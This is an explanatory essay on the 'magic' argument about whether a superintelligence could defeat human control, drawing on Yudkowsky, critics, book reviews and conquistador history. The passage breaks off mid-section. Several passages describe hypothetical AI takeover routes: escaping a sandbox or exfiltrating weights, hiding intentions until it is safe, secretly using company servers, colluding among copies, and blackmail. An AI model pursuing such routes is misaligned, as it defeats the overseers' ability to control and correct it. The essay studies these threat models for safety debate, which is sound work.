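# Could a superintelligence beat us in ways we cannot foresee? The "magic" argument and diminishing returns to astonishment

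## What the argument says and what its terms mean

The "magic" argument comes from the debate over whether humans could keep control of an artificial intelligence (AI) far smarter than they are. Its proponents hold that a defender who understands an area poorly should expect a smarter opponent to win there, using strategies the defender could not have imagined or would not have recognised as winning. Critics reply that each advance in understanding leaves fewer and smaller surprises of this kind, a thesis called diminishing returns to astonishment.

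The standard example is the air conditioner. Suppose someone asks a clever person of the 10th century how people a thousand years later will cool their houses. The clever person understands the problem and can offer real answers, such as building somewhere colder or, in an example from *Strong uncontainability*, an article on the discussion site LessWrong, diverting a stream through the living room. They will not arrive at an air conditioner, and showing them the blueprint hardly helps. The machine compresses a gas, which makes it hot, sheds that heat outdoors, and lets the fluid expand again indoors, where it turns cold. Someone who does not know how pressure relates to temperature, or that electricity can drive a compressor, sees a drawing of pipes and a box and has no reason to expect cold air. (Some versions use the 11th or the 13th century. Nothing hangs on it.)

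### Three kinds of surprise

The example is useful because it separates three situations that are easy to run together.

One is the unpredicted move. A person playing against IBM's chess program Deep Blue cannot say where it will move next. *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on Arbital, a website that explained ideas in AI alignment, points out that anyone who could predict Deep Blue's moves exactly could play just as well by making them. This is called Vingean unpredictability, after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge. The human player still knows every rule of chess and can confidently predict who will win, which matters most.

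A thought experiment in the same article illustrates this mixture of ignorance and confidence. Suppose Deep Blue has 20 legal moves and its opponent, with no idea which it will choose, gives each a well-calibrated probability of 5%. A second player, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random with those same probabilities. On each turn, the opponent makes the same predictions about both players' moves, yet expects to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. A strange move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder, but one from Deep Blue is probably a strong move that the opponent had underrated, because Deep Blue chooses the move it rates highest.

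Surprise alone does not prove that the other side is smarter. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and the main developer of the magic argument, made this point early. Yudkowsky (2015) observed in *Cognitive uncontainability* that a program may search among options that humans handle badly, and so produce strategies nobody foresaw while being less competent than humans overall.

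The air conditioner illustrates a different problem, the unrecognised solution, in which the defender sees the whole plan in advance and still does not expect it to work. *Strong uncontainability* calls an agent "strongly uncontainable" when it has strategies that we would not think likely to succeed, even if told exactly what they were, until we also learned further facts about the world. This is worse for a defender than an unpredicted move. A general who intercepts the enemy's plan can normally prepare for it, but interception does little good if he cannot see why the plan would work. The remedy is explanation. A few lessons on gases and electricity would let the 10th-century reader see why the machine cools a room.

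A superintelligence's strategy might also be inexplicable, meaning that humans could not understand it even if it were explained to them. A chimpanzee, for example, could not understand an air conditioner however patient the teacher. *Strong uncontainability* leaves open whether a superintelligence would have powers that humans could not understand even after seeing them used. It sets aside the trivial exception that a person with enough paper and a set of rules could simulate by hand a mind that does understand them.

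The magic argument is mainly about unrecognised solutions. Yudkowsky's best-known statement of it is in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (June 2022, last revised May 2025). He wrote that people should expect to be defeated by "magic" in a complicated domain they understand poorly, meaning that someone who saw the strategy "would not understand why that strategy worked". He introduced the phrase with the example of an air conditioner, whose design exploits laws of physics that people of the 13th century did not know. Those people lack information, which suggests that he meant an unrecognised strategy, although the phrase alone could also describe an inexplicable one.

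### The terms

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, define a superintelligence as a machine intelligence that "exceeds every human at almost every mental task". By "exceeds" they mean greatly exceeds, since their longer definition describes a mind "much more capable than any human" at almost every kind of prediction and of steering events towards a goal. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* uses a stricter definition, which requires being better than all humans at every cognitive problem. The definition with "almost" is better, because on some problems a competent person already does as well as possible.

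The argument always has to name a domain, because a superintelligence would have no advantage in some of them. A domain is a field of action with its own rules, such as chess, chemistry, computer networks or human psychology. In tic-tac-toe, anyone who knows the basic strategy can force a draw against any opponent, as long as both sides are confined to the game. Keeping a superintelligence confined is the difficult part. Yudkowsky imagined a tic-tac-toe program that turns some of its transistors into a radio, gets onto the Internet and offers a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch the human player in the face. Anyone who calls a domain safe therefore has to show both that people understand it and that the opponent must stay inside it. Yudkowsky and others call a domain "rich" when, as *Rich domain* puts it more formally, we can neither search it for all the best strategies nor easily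 prove what is impossible in it.

In this debate, "magic" means a strategy that obeys the real rules of the world but works through facts the defender does not know. Whether a strategy counts as magic therefore depends on the defender. An air conditioner, for example, would be magic to a 10th-century householder but not to a repair technician.

Much of the disagreement depends on the distinction between a domain's rules and their consequences, meaning everything the rules allow. Someone can know all the rules but few of the consequences. A beginner can learn the rules of chess in an afternoon, but no human has ever known best play. The 10th-century householder was missing a rule. *Advanced agent properties* ties strong uncontainability to that situation, in which "we don't know all the rules" of the domain. *Strong uncontainability* is looser. It describes strategies that run through "causal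 domains you can't currently model", which could also apply to a defender who knows every relevant rule but has not worked out what follows from them.

The looser reading makes the argument much harder to refute, because people know the full consequences of very few things more complicated than tic-tac-toe. It also makes the argument less alarming, because a defender who knows the rules can check a proposed strategy step by step, at least if it is short enough, while the householder, who doesn't know the rules, cannot. The difference is less clear when the strategy is long, since a chess player shown the first move of a very deep combination may not see why it is good.

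### The opposing thesis

The best example on the other side is turning lead into gold. An atom of lead has 82 protons in its nucleus and an atom of gold has 79. Chemical reactions rearrange the electrons around nuclei but don't change the nuclei. So no chemical reagent turns lead into gold, and even a chemist of unlimited intelligence would not find one. *Strong uncontainability* itself offers this as an argument against expecting magic everywhere (it exempts radioactive reagents, whose nuclei do change). The bound is trustworthy because people have measured the rules of chemistry very precisely and know from the underlying physics why those rules hold, so it does not rest on a long record of failed attempts.

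The general version of this claim is the thesis of diminishing returns to astonishment, that surprises become rarer and smaller as people understand a domain better. The example of lead and gold supports only the first part, that surprises become rarer. To support the second, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, uses the example of the Earth's shape. Greek philosophers of the 5th century BCE thought it was a sphere, and Newton later made a small correction, to an ellipsoid. The post then imagines asking a superhuman AI in 2100 how to make more paperclips. Its author does not expect the advice to be "unrecognizable magic", because people already understand fairly well how to make paperclips by rearranging the atoms in ore.

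That seems right about paperclips, but it is less clear that it applies to a fight. A factory owner cares about how much better the best method is than the current one, and if the current one is decent, the difference may well be modest. A defender can lose because of a single gap in their understanding, even if they understand the rest of the domain well.

An episode of the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2025) sets out a standard retort to any claim of impossibility, along with the view it opposes. Sober people say that some of the feats in writing about superintelligence, such as building nanomachines from simple components, may be physically impossible, and that intelligence does not help anyone do the physically impossible. The retort is that a chimpanzee in a tree might feel just as sure that no human could reach it, because it has never conceived of ladders, chainsaws or helicopters. This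 works against confidence that comes from being unable to think of a way, but it does little to weaken the chemist's confidence about lead, which comes from a theory of what atoms are.

Both sides of the debate use the example of turning lead into gold. In 2008 Yudkowsky listed it among the feats that a prophet of 1900 would have ruled out and that people achieved before the century was over. Both uses are correct, because physicists did it by changing the nuclei, which chemists still cannot do. Before the nucleus was discovered, very few people would have seen any difference between the claim that no chemical reagent will turn lead into gold, which has held up, and the claim that nobody ever will, which failed within a lifetime or so.

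So the two theses are compatible as stated. Yudkowsky grants that a superintelligence might not beat a human at tic-tac-toe, and the other side can accept that air conditioners would have baffled people in the 10th century. The two sides disagree about which domains are like chemistry, which are still like cooling a house in the year 950, and how often an opponent blocked in one domain can succeed through another.

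### Where the idea came from

People have long found it easier to predict a feat than to predict how it will be done. Around 1260 the English friar Roger Bacon predicted fast ships steered by one man, cars that no animal pulls, and a flying machine, and insisted that there was "no magic whatsoever" in them. He thought the flyer would turn a crank to beat a pair of artificial wings (*In the Cloud*, an extract in Lapham's Quarterly), but people learned to fly by other means.

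The word "magic" in this debate probably comes from the science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke, whose third law holds that any sufficiently advanced technology is indistinguishable from magic. Clarke's law involves no opponent and describes how a working device looks to a bystander, who feels the cold air but cannot say how the machine makes it. Yudkowsky's defender has the machine's design but does not know that it will produce cold air.

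Vinge wrote about the unpredicted move. *Vinge's Law* quotes his account of trying to write a story about a human with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell sent it back, saying "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge concluded that authors should keep such characters offstage, or show them as children or in disguise. Yudkowsky later turned this into a rule that characters cannot be significantly smarter than their authors. Vinge did not call any of this magic, but he did remark that Mark Twain could have predicted television and a dog never could, which comes closer to the inexplicable strategy.

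The term appears in "Recursion, Magic", a post Yudkowsky wrote in November 2008 during a long debate with the economist Robin Hanson about how suddenly a self-improving AI might gain power. "Magic" was the last of five reasons Yudkowsky gave for expecting jumps, after cascades, cycles, insight and recursion. He meant feats that earlier people had thought impossible or had never thought of. He wrote that Victorians asked about the future would have talked of flying machines and gigantic engines, and a few visionaries would have added space travel, but "Nanotechnology, not so much." He also compared it to what a gun is to a wolf. This idea is broader and vaguer than the later one because it covers any large surprise about what is achievable. Yudkowsky used it to argue about the speed of progress, and his argument did not involve a defender inspecting a plan. In the comments printed with the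 post, Hanson challenged him on recursion but did not address magic.

The Arbital articles of 2015 gave the precise version. *Cognitive uncontainability* does not use the word "magic" and separates strategies we fail to imagine from those we "wouldn't understand even if we caught a glimpse of them in advance". Others have not always kept this distinction. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy treats "cognitive uncontainability" as another name for the unpredictability of AI and places it beside results such as Rice's theorem, which shows that no general method can decide whether an arbitrary program will behave in a given way. But a proof that we cannot predict a program does not show that we would fail to recognise its plan. *AGI Ruin* then combined the word "magic" with the precise meaning and applied them to the human mind as a domain that people understand poorly.

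The 2025 book relies more on unpredictable moves. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), it compares a superintelligence to Stockfish, a chess engine that will beat any human although nobody can say by which moves. Yudkowsky and Soares call the outcome of a conflict with a superintelligence an "easy call" and the superintelligence's methods a "hard call". The argument also involves unknown technology. On the book's website, in *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, they describe the exact technologies in their story as speculative and say it is easier to predict that a superintelligence's technology would run close to the limits of physics. On this view, physical law limits what a superintelligence can do, and the surprises come from consequences of laws that people may already know.

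### What lies outside the argument

The magic argument is not about whether an AI would want to fight anyone. *AGI Ruin* treats motives separately, claiming that a mind of any intelligence can have almost any goal, that most goals give it reasons to seize resources, and that engineers do not know how to give it the right ones. Someone could accept the magic argument and reject all of those claims, or the reverse. The argument is also not about when superintelligence will arrive. Yudkowsky spends one line of the essay saying that people will probably build such systems soon, then explains that his subject is the danger. The magic argument bears on the second of three questions that a Lawfare review of the 2025 book finds open in the book's case: how hard it is to align an AI with human aims, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first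 superhuman system exists.

Even in the book, the magic argument is only one route to the conclusion that humanity would lose. According to AI Frontiers, the book's illustrative story suggests that an AI no brighter than a moderately gifted human genius could outcompete people, because it could copy itself almost at once, think faster and work without rest. In *Book Review*, a LessWrong reviewer expects AIs to invent technologies that nobody is now considering, but thinks a superintelligence would get what it wanted even without them. If the reviewer is right, humanity would lose even if the magic argument were completely refuted, and by means that everyone could understand.

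## The argument step by step, and the first objections to it

Proponents usually make the magic argument through examples. Written out in steps, it runs roughly as follows.

1. When an opponent is better than you in a domain, you cannot predict its exact moves, although you can predict that it will do well.
2. Most real domains are rich: people can neither search them for all the best strategies nor easily prove what is impossible in them.
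3. In a rich domain, a much smarter opponent may know facts that you lack, and may win by a strategy you would not have expected to work.
4. So a list of the routes you have thought of and blocked tells you little about whether you are safe.

*AGI Ruin* concludes that people should expect to be defeated, a stronger claim than step 4. A defender with an incomplete list of routes has no good reason to feel safe. But the defender loses only if an open route exists and the opponent finds it in time and has the means to use it. Critics mostly dispute these unstated conditions.

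### Unpredictable moves, predictable results

The claim about moves is the most secure part of the argument. It fails in domains so simple and closed that people already know the best play, as Arbital acknowledges. It is also weaker than it sounds, because being unable to predict every move doesn't prevent us from predicting some of them. A beginner who cannot predict a grandmaster's whole game can still predict that the grandmaster will recapture after a queen trade begins.

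The claim about results also depends on knowing what the opponent is trying to achieve, and on skill mattering more than luck or starting strength. Chess meets both conditions, since Deep Blue's programmers built it to win and both sides start with the same pieces, but a conflict with an AI might meet neither. Arbital argues that you can sometimes make predictions without knowing the goal. Someone who found a well-designed alien machine could recognise its superconducting cables as an efficient way to carry power without knowing what the power was for. That supports a prediction that a superintelligence would gather energy and use it efficiently, but it isn't enough to predict who would win a fight.

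Some popular versions drop the claim about results. The blog Wait But Why (2015) said that "there is no way to know what ASI will do" (ASI is artificial superintelligence) or what the consequences for humans would be. Arbital explicitly rejects this view. The view is also incompatible with the magic argument, because someone who can know nothing about the consequences cannot predict that humans will be defeated.

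In *Unpredictability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2019) turned the claim about moves into a short proof by contradiction. As with Deep Blue, anyone who could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions could make the same ones. That person would be as smart as the superintelligence, which the definition of superintelligence rules out.

At most, this shows that nobody can predict all of a superintelligence's decisions. A person might predict nine in ten and still be far less capable. The definition is also about intelligence in general, which differs from skill in one domain. In tic-tac-toe, you can predict that a superintelligence trying not to lose will block your line of two, but this doesn't make you its equal at anything else. To prove unpredictability in a particular domain, Yampolskiy would have to assume that the machine is better than people in that domain. His rule of thumb that surprise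 grows in proportion to the difference in intelligence between the predictor and the predicted has the same problem. In tic-tac-toe, surprise stays near zero however large the difference gets. The rule leaves out how well people understand the domain, which is what the debate is about.

The proof also does not rule out bounds on outcomes. A defender can bound the outcome without predicting the opponent's move, by showing that no action open to the opponent leads to an outcome the defender fears. For example, a chemist can say that no chemical reagent will turn lead into gold without knowing which reagents a superintelligence would try first.

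Yampolskiy accepts much of this. He allows that people may predict an overall outcome with some statistical certainty, and cites work by Israeli and Goldenfeld on processes whose detailed behaviour nobody can work out by a shortcut. They found that some of these are still predictable at a coarser scale. He also quotes two people who thought they could say something about a world after superintelligence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom expected the superintelligence to spread through space in a growing sphere, at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. Michael Nielsen suggested using the laws of physics to exclude possibilities. (Bostrom's prediction is a reminder that a predictable outcome need not be a pleasant one.)

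Yampolskiy nevertheless concludes that unpredictability will "forever make 100% safe AI an impossibility". This needs a separate argument, because safety concerns outcomes. The main difficulty with bounds is that, to show that no available action leads to disaster, a defender must know which actions are available and what each would do.

### Which domains are rich

Richness depends on who is judging, and a domain can meet one of the two conditions for richness more fully than the other. Chess is far too large and irregular for people to search for all the best strategies, but its rules let them prove that some things are impossible. For example, no player can ever get a bishop from a white square to a black one.

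Proponents arrange their examples on a scale that starts with tic-tac-toe, chess and Go as pure logic, followed by real-world tic-tac-toe, the human brain, the Internet and finally the real world as a whole. Real-world tic-tac-toe surprisingly ranks above Go because a physical game has many more options than the rules mention. A chess player who wants to win by any means can annoy the opponent, bribe them with candy, drug them, shoot them, switch the pieces when they look away, or sabotage the cameras so that the opponent seems to have cheated. Machines have also found unexpected options. An evolutionary algorithm, a program that improves designs by random variation and selection, once produced a clock circuit by arranging transistors into a radio.

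These examples show that real domains have more connections than their official rules suggest. They are weaker evidence that those connections would baffle anyone. A child could understand nearly every item on the chess list, and tournament organisers already guard against several of them. The circuit is a better example, because the people who set up such a search may not think of radio. But an engineer who saw the circuit could presumably work out why it kept time.

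"Almost all real domains are rich" is also vague, and Yudkowsky offered a more precise claim in its place. He proposed assigning at least a 1/3 probability that a superintelligence is cognitively uncontainable if its options are more complicated than those of a "provability oracle". Such an oracle can only report whether statements have proofs in Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory, the standard axioms of mathematics.

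The claim is more modest than what *AGI Ruin* claims. "Uncontainable" is used here in its ordinary sense, to mean that people cannot hold all of the agent's possible strategies in their minds or say precisely what it can and cannot do. They could still recognise a winning plan on sight, and the agent could still lose.

The figure of 1/3 is a judgement with no calculation behind it. *The false confidence theorem and Bayesian reasoning*, a post on LessWrong, warns about numbers of this kind. Someone who knows little about a subject may say that a probability below 10% would be overconfident, but their ignorance doesn't rule out a true value of one in a million. Yudkowsky partly avoids this problem because he presents 1/3 as a subjective probability, a description of what people should believe given what they know. The problem would be serious if someone used 1/3 in a longer calculation as though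 they had measured it.

### Facts the defender lacks

A rich domain does not automatically favour the attacker. People don't know the best strategies in it, but the attacker may not know them either. Step 3 therefore needs a reason to think that a superintelligence would know useful facts that people lack. Yudkowsky gives two general reasons.

One is that people have only partly explored some domains. His example is human psychology, which is complicated, contains many unknown pathways, and has often surprised people when someone found a new way to exploit it. These surprises are decent evidence that more exploits remain, but weaker evidence about how powerful those exploits are.

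The other support is Yudkowsky's comparison between centuries. He argues that the 10th century could not have contained the 20th, even though the people in both belonged to the same species. A superintelligence would also have a better mind than ours. He also asks why we think ours is the first generation to have the true laws of the universe.

The comparison also supports an objection. If people's brains were much the same in both centuries, better brains cannot explain the difference. The 20th century had a thousand more years of experiments, instruments and accumulated wealth, and a superintelligence would need some substitute for them. It could begin by reading everything people have written, but that would only give it facts somebody already knows. To learn anything new, it would have to reason better from the same evidence or run new experiments, which take time and equipment.

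Yudkowsky weighs two considerations against these supports. The first is that people understand some domains very well, such as the chemistry of lead and gold. The second is the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of anyone else in such an old and large universe.

The Fermi argument starts from the fact that we see no sign of alien civilisations. If physics permitted some unknown way of travelling faster than light to places nobody has visited before, civilisations from much further away would have had time to reach Earth, and their absence would be harder to explain. Their absence is therefore some evidence that no such method exists. The same reasoning counts against any other power that would let an agent spread quickly across the universe or visibly rearrange it.

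Yudkowsky calls this evidence weak, and he is right. If there are no other civilizations, the empty sky is no evidence about what physics permits. It is also little evidence about feats that nobody could see from another star, which would include most ways of defeating humanity on Earth, such as an engineered disease.

### What a list of blocked routes is worth

A made-up example shows how the fourth step depends on what a defender knows. Suppose the defender has overlooked *n* routes, each of which would work with probability 0.02, independently of the others. All of them fail with probability (1 − 0.02)^*n*, so at least one works with probability 1 − (1 − 0.02)^*n*.

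| Overlooked routes (*n*) | Chance that at least one works |
|---|---|
| 5 | 10% |
| 10 | 18% |
| 20 | 33% |
| 50 | 64% |
| 200 | 98% |

These numbers are only an illustration, not estimates about AI, but they show why both sides of the debate can sound reasonable. Each overlooked route is unlikely to work, so a critic can fairly call any one of them implausible, but with 50 of them the defender still probably loses.

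Understanding helps by lowering *n*. A defender might discover that 40 of the 50 routes rely on a mechanism that cannot work, which reduces the risk from 64% to 18%. Finding and closing five more reduces it to 10%. Understanding can also lower the chance that each route works. Fifty routes that each work with probability 0.002 are about as dangerous as five that each work with probability 0.02.

However, the early drop from 200 overlooked routes to 50 removes three quarters of the possible surprises and still leaves the defender more likely to lose than not. Even the final 10% chance of losing would be a terrible risk if human survival were at stake. So the thesis of diminishing returns to astonishment could be correct, and surprises could become much rarer, without the defender becoming safe.

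The assumption of independence matters a great deal. If a single electronic lock with a 2% chance of failing controls all 50 doors, each door is still open with probability 0.02, but they are all open or all shut, so the intruder's chance of getting in is 2%. If instead exactly one of the 50 doors, chosen at random, is unlocked, each door again has a 2% chance of being open, but there is certainly a way in. The same *n* and the same 0.02 can therefore give any answer from 2% to 100%, depending on how the routes are related.

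The formula gives the chance that a working route exists, but the attacker still has to find it. Suppose the attacker tries the 50 independent routes one at a time, and each failure has a one-in-ten chance of exposing the attack and ending it. The attacker then succeeds about 17% of the time, down from 64%. A superintelligence might avoid much of this risk by testing routes in simulation or by reasoning about them first. How far it could do so depends on whether it can work out the missing facts or has to measure them.

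Blocking routes one by one leaves open those that nobody has thought of. A defender gains much more from a barrier at a point that many routes have to pass through, such as the channel by which an AI communicates with the outside world, because it also blocks some of the overlooked routes. Yudkowsky has treated the value of such barriers as an open question, asking how confident anyone could reasonably be, under the best conditions, of having really contained an AI in a computational sandbox with no rich output channels. "Is it more like 20% or 80%?" he wrote. Even 20% would be much better than nothing, but too low to rely on.

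### Chapter 6 of the 2025 book and its reviewers

In "We'd Lose", chapter 6 of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence would defeat humanity. *Resources for Chapter 6*, on the book's website, lists the questions the chapter takes up: how an AI could beat humanity in a fight, how it could threaten anyone while stuck inside a computer, whether Yudkowsky and Soares are imagining impossible technology, and whether a decisive technological advantage would take a long time to develop.

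In their answer about computers, according to AI Frontiers, they expect an AI to get money and pay people, or to blackmail them with stolen secrets, and later to take over machinery and robots. None of this involves magic. Their real-world example is Truth Terminal, a language model with an X account that asked its audience for funds to hire a server and held more than $50 million in cryptocurrency by September 2025.

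The "magic" part of the argument concerns how a superintelligence would fight. In a passage quoted in the newsletter Transformer's *Book Review*, Yudkowsky and Soares guess that it would attack with "weird technology that we didn't even think was possible", and compare humanity to the Aztecs facing guns. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, reports a similar comparison with a cavalry regiment of 1825 facing a modern military. He also explains why they expect in their book that an AI would think faster than people. Transistors switch much faster than neurons usually fire, so an AI could in principle think thousands of times faster.

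Reviewers disagreed about this step more than one might expect. Transformer's reviewer disliked much of the book but thought it explained very well why nobody can predict how a superintelligence would kill people. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* accepted the step and questioned other parts of the book. Its reviewer, a parent, argues from the experience of planning much better than a five-year-old. Young children don't know which clues give them away, such as the superglue on their hands. If they try to trap a parent in a room so that they can eat ice cream, the plan fails because they don't know what that would take.

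This example illustrates strong uncontainability well, and it does not depend on exotic technology. It is less clear how much of the parent's advantage comes from intelligence. The parent also has decades of experience, is physically stronger, and owns the house. A brilliant newcomer to the planet would start without the physical strength or the property.

Scott Alexander, in the *Book Review* on Astral Codex Ten, thought the chapter was out of date for a different reason. Around 2005, people objected that nobody would be foolish enough to give an AI access to the Internet or to factories, so Yudkowsky and Soares worked out elaborate ways it might get access anyway. Alexander now considers "lol" the only reasonable response, since investors will compete to build automated factories for the AI. If he is right, much of the ingenuity in the magic argument is unnecessary, because an AI that already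 has access doesn't need an unforeseen way to get it.

The most direct attack came from Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, which considers this step the weakest in the book. The reviewer first points out that Yudkowsky and Soares write in one chapter that nobody could predict the specific results of evolution, such as the peacock's tail, "no matter how clever you are", yet in another they expect a superintelligence to master DNA within about a week and design custom life forms. The reviewer thinks that some systems, including living organisms, wars and elections, are too complex for any mind to understand fully, so even a superintelligence has to run slow, error-prone experiments at some point.

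The tension is real but may not defeat the argument, because a designer can choose which problem to solve. Engineers build reliable bridges without predicting what every atom in them will do, because they pick designs that tolerate their ignorance. Kraus reports that Yudkowsky and Soares give a similar answer about biochemistry. They expect a superintelligence to use advanced simulations, extract all it can from existing data, build in wide margins for remaining uncertainty, and use its first experiments to make faster laboratories. Kraus accepts that this could bring very large speed-ups, but doubts that it would make something like microscopic self-replicating factories easy, especially for an AI only moderately beyond human ability. The point about experiments is therefore weaker but still holds, since experiments would slow the attacker down by some unknown amount, and a delay matters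 when the defender can respond.

Understanding AI also calls chess a poor model for conflict. Both players see the whole board, the rules are simple, and the two sides start with equal forces, so a small difference in skill can decide the game. A rogue AI would start with far fewer resources than governments and large companies. The reviewer points out that Enrico Fermi, Leo Szilard and Alan Turing helped win a world war but gained little political power from it. This shows that a few brilliant people working inside a state do not automatically take it over. It shows less about an opponent that has left the institution, can copy itself and is trying to seize power, which Fermi, as far as anyone knows, never tried to do.

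Another of the review's suggestions, that the real contest may be between the best AI and humans advised by the second-best, is harder to dismiss. A person playing a chess engine can get about an even chance by running a second copy and playing the moves it recommends. Similar help from an AI would undermine step 3, because the defenders would have a way to learn the facts they lack. But this works only if the second AI is nearly as good and gives honest advice. By Kraus's account, Yudkowsky and Soares doubt the advice would be honest, because people wouldn't know how to keep any such systems on their side and the AIs might collude. The dispute here is about alignment rather than magic, and Kraus replies that alignment may be easier than they think and need not be perfect to prevent widespread collusion.

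Kraus also reviews the obstacles that the AI overcomes in the book's story, and finds that people could have made many of them harder. Developers could react to warning signs, such as an AI thinking in a language they can't interpret. Companies could make a model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned) harder to steal, and biology laboratories could tighten their security. An AI that cannot get a copy of itself out loses every plan that begins with an unmonitored copy, including plans nobody has imagined. A proponent's reply that these measures only lengthen the list of blocked routes would therefore be too quick in the case of the weights.

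### Whether evidence could count against it

The argument can look unfalsifiable. If someone names a way a superintelligence could beat us, and a defender explains how to block it, the proponent answers that a superintelligence would use a different one. If nobody can name a way, the proponent says that the argument predicts this.

In *More Was Possible* (2025), Collier makes a broader complaint of this kind, calling the book's thesis "selectively permeable to evidence". Yudkowsky reached his main conclusions when he expected programmers to write AIs by hand, and he kept them after companies began training neural networks instead. *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, another semi-outsider review*, on LessWrong, lists the features the book attributes to the problem, including untestability, irreversibility and sudden catastrophe. The reviewer says the combination feels theological rather than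 scientific, but concedes in a footnote that it could still be true.

Alexander replies that some people who demand a precise mathematical model before anyone may warn of a disaster also worry about AI eroding social trust, for which they have no such model. That is fair, but it does not answer Collier, because a claim can be testable without being proven, and a reader may reasonably ask that it be testable.

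Whether the magic argument is testable depends on how its proponents state it. No observation could refute the claim that some winning strategy exists that nobody has imagined. But proponents also claim that in domains people understand poorly, stronger players often win by means that experts had dismissed or never considered. People can check this against the record of games, science and software. If experts' firm judgements about what is impossible nearly always held up, even in young fields, that would count heavily against the argument. Likewise, a steady supply of large surprises in old and well-studied domains would count against the critics' thesis.

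Collier's complaint about unchanging conclusions has less force here than elsewhere, because the magic argument never depended on how people build the AI. It depends on the size of the gap between the AI and its opponents. Collier notes that Yudkowsky once expected AIs to spend almost no time between the level of a village idiot and that of Einstein, but they have spent plenty of time there. If progress stays gradual, defenders will meet smaller surprises before larger ones and can learn from them. Yudkowsky has answered that his arguments do not require a fast rise. That seems correct for the claim that a vastly superior mind would win, but a gradual rise makes it less likely that such a mind would face defenders who had never met anything like it.

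### "Intelligence is not magic"

People use this slogan to make two different objections. One is that no amount of intelligence can break the laws of physics. Everyone in the debate accepts this, and "magic" in the sense used here obeys those laws by definition. The other is that intelligence achieves less than its admirers think, so even a superintelligence would not do anything very strange.

Expertium's *Intelligence Is Not Magic, But Your Threshold For “Magic” Is Pretty Low* answers the second objection with examples of human feats. Trevor Rainbolt identified Indonesia from a photograph of nothing but blue sky. Stephen Wiltshire spent 20 minutes in a helicopter over New York and made a 19-foot drawing of the city with the right number of windows and floors. Magnus Carlsen has played ten people at chess blindfolded. Joaquín "El Chapo" Guzmán ran a drug empire from prison, and the FBI negotiator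 Chris Voss persuaded two armed bank robbers over the phone to surrender.

The examples show that people underestimate what is possible within rules they already know. Someone who had never heard of Guzmán might have thought that imprisoning a drug lord would end his business. But these are the most impressive cases, and a collection of Rainbolt's best guesses would not show how often he misses. None of the examples relies on facts unknown to science, either. A prison governor who saw Guzmán's plan in advance would have understood it. Expertium thus makes a good case that a superintelligence would surprise us, but a much weaker case that its methods would baffle us.

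### Defeat without an unforeseeable strategy

Holden Karnofsky thinks there is good reason to worry even without the magic argument. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay on his blog Cold Takes, he describes the standard case, in which a superintelligence hacks, manipulates and invents its way to victory. He then assumes that AIs are no more capable than humans and asks only whether they could win, leaving aside why they would attack.

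His answer rests on how many copies of an AI could run at once. Training an AI takes far more computing power than running it. Using estimates from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, Karnofsky supposes that the first AI able to do any job a human could do remotely arrives around 2036. Its developer could then use the computing power that trained it to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is more than 1,000 times the number of employees at Intel or Google, and roughly 5–10% of the world's working-age population. A later date would make these figures larger, so an earlier one should make them smaller. The copies could earn money and rent more hardware, which might soon bring their number into the billions.

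The obvious objection is that people could switch off the servers. Karnofsky expects the AIs to behave well until they have somewhere safe to run. They might recruit human allies to rent property for them, or pretend to work for their company while using its servers for their own purposes. He also thinks rival companies' AIs might not restore the balance, because if the AIs work together, what matters is their total strength against that of humans. This argument depends heavily on cooperation, since hundreds of millions of copies that do not coordinate, or that report one another, would be much less dangerous.

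Defenders can plan against this threat, but not against magic. Every step is familiar from revolutions, organised crime or fraud, so governments know roughly what to watch for: who owns the servers, where the money goes, and whether the copies are communicating in secret. But large numbers of copies would also strengthen the magic argument. A lone attacker may run out of time searching 50 unlikely routes, whereas a hundred million copies could investigate them all at once.

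## When societies and armies met weapons they did not know

Yudkowsky and Soares compare humanity facing a superintelligence to the Aztecs facing guns. People have met unfamiliar weapons often enough that we can test such comparisons against history. If the magic argument is right, the surprised side should tend to lose, and should lose because it does not understand how the other side is winning. If the defenders did understand but had worse armour or fewer allies, their defeat supports an argument about strength instead.

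### The Spanish in Mexico and Peru

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who says he is not a historian, set out the main facts in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, an essay for the research group AI Impacts. Hernán Cortés landed in Yucatán in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannon. The Aztec empire had several million people, more than 200,000 of them in its capital, Tenochtitlan. Cortés talked his way into the city, took the emperor hostage in his own palace and ruled through him for a time. In July 1520, with the inhabitants in revolt, the Spaniards fought their way out at night with heavy losses. By the final assault in May 1521, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and 80,000 to 200,000 local allies against 80,000 to 300,000 Aztec warriors, and he won.

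Francisco Pizarro arrived in Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers. The Inca empire was larger than the Aztec one, but it was in the middle of a civil war and a plague. Pizarro got a meeting with the emperor by promising that he came in peace, then killed the emperor's retinue with a volley of gunfire and took him hostage.

Guns were the most obviously foreign thing the Spaniards had, and they frightened people. Kokotajlo thinks that fear and confusion probably helped keep the rest of the emperor's forces from attacking after the ambush. But the Incas decided fairly early that the Spaniards were ordinary men, and he reports a consensus among modern historians that most Aztecs never seriously took them for gods. A warrior who saw his arrows bounce off a steel breastplate understood what it did, but nobody he knew could make one. In *predictions questions about conquistadors*, a list of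 guesses from before he read the histories, Kokotajlo ranked armour as the technology that mattered most to Cortés, followed by horses, steel weapons and guns. He gave the full ranking only a 20% chance of being right. If it is roughly right, the defenders understood the most useful technologies but could not match them.

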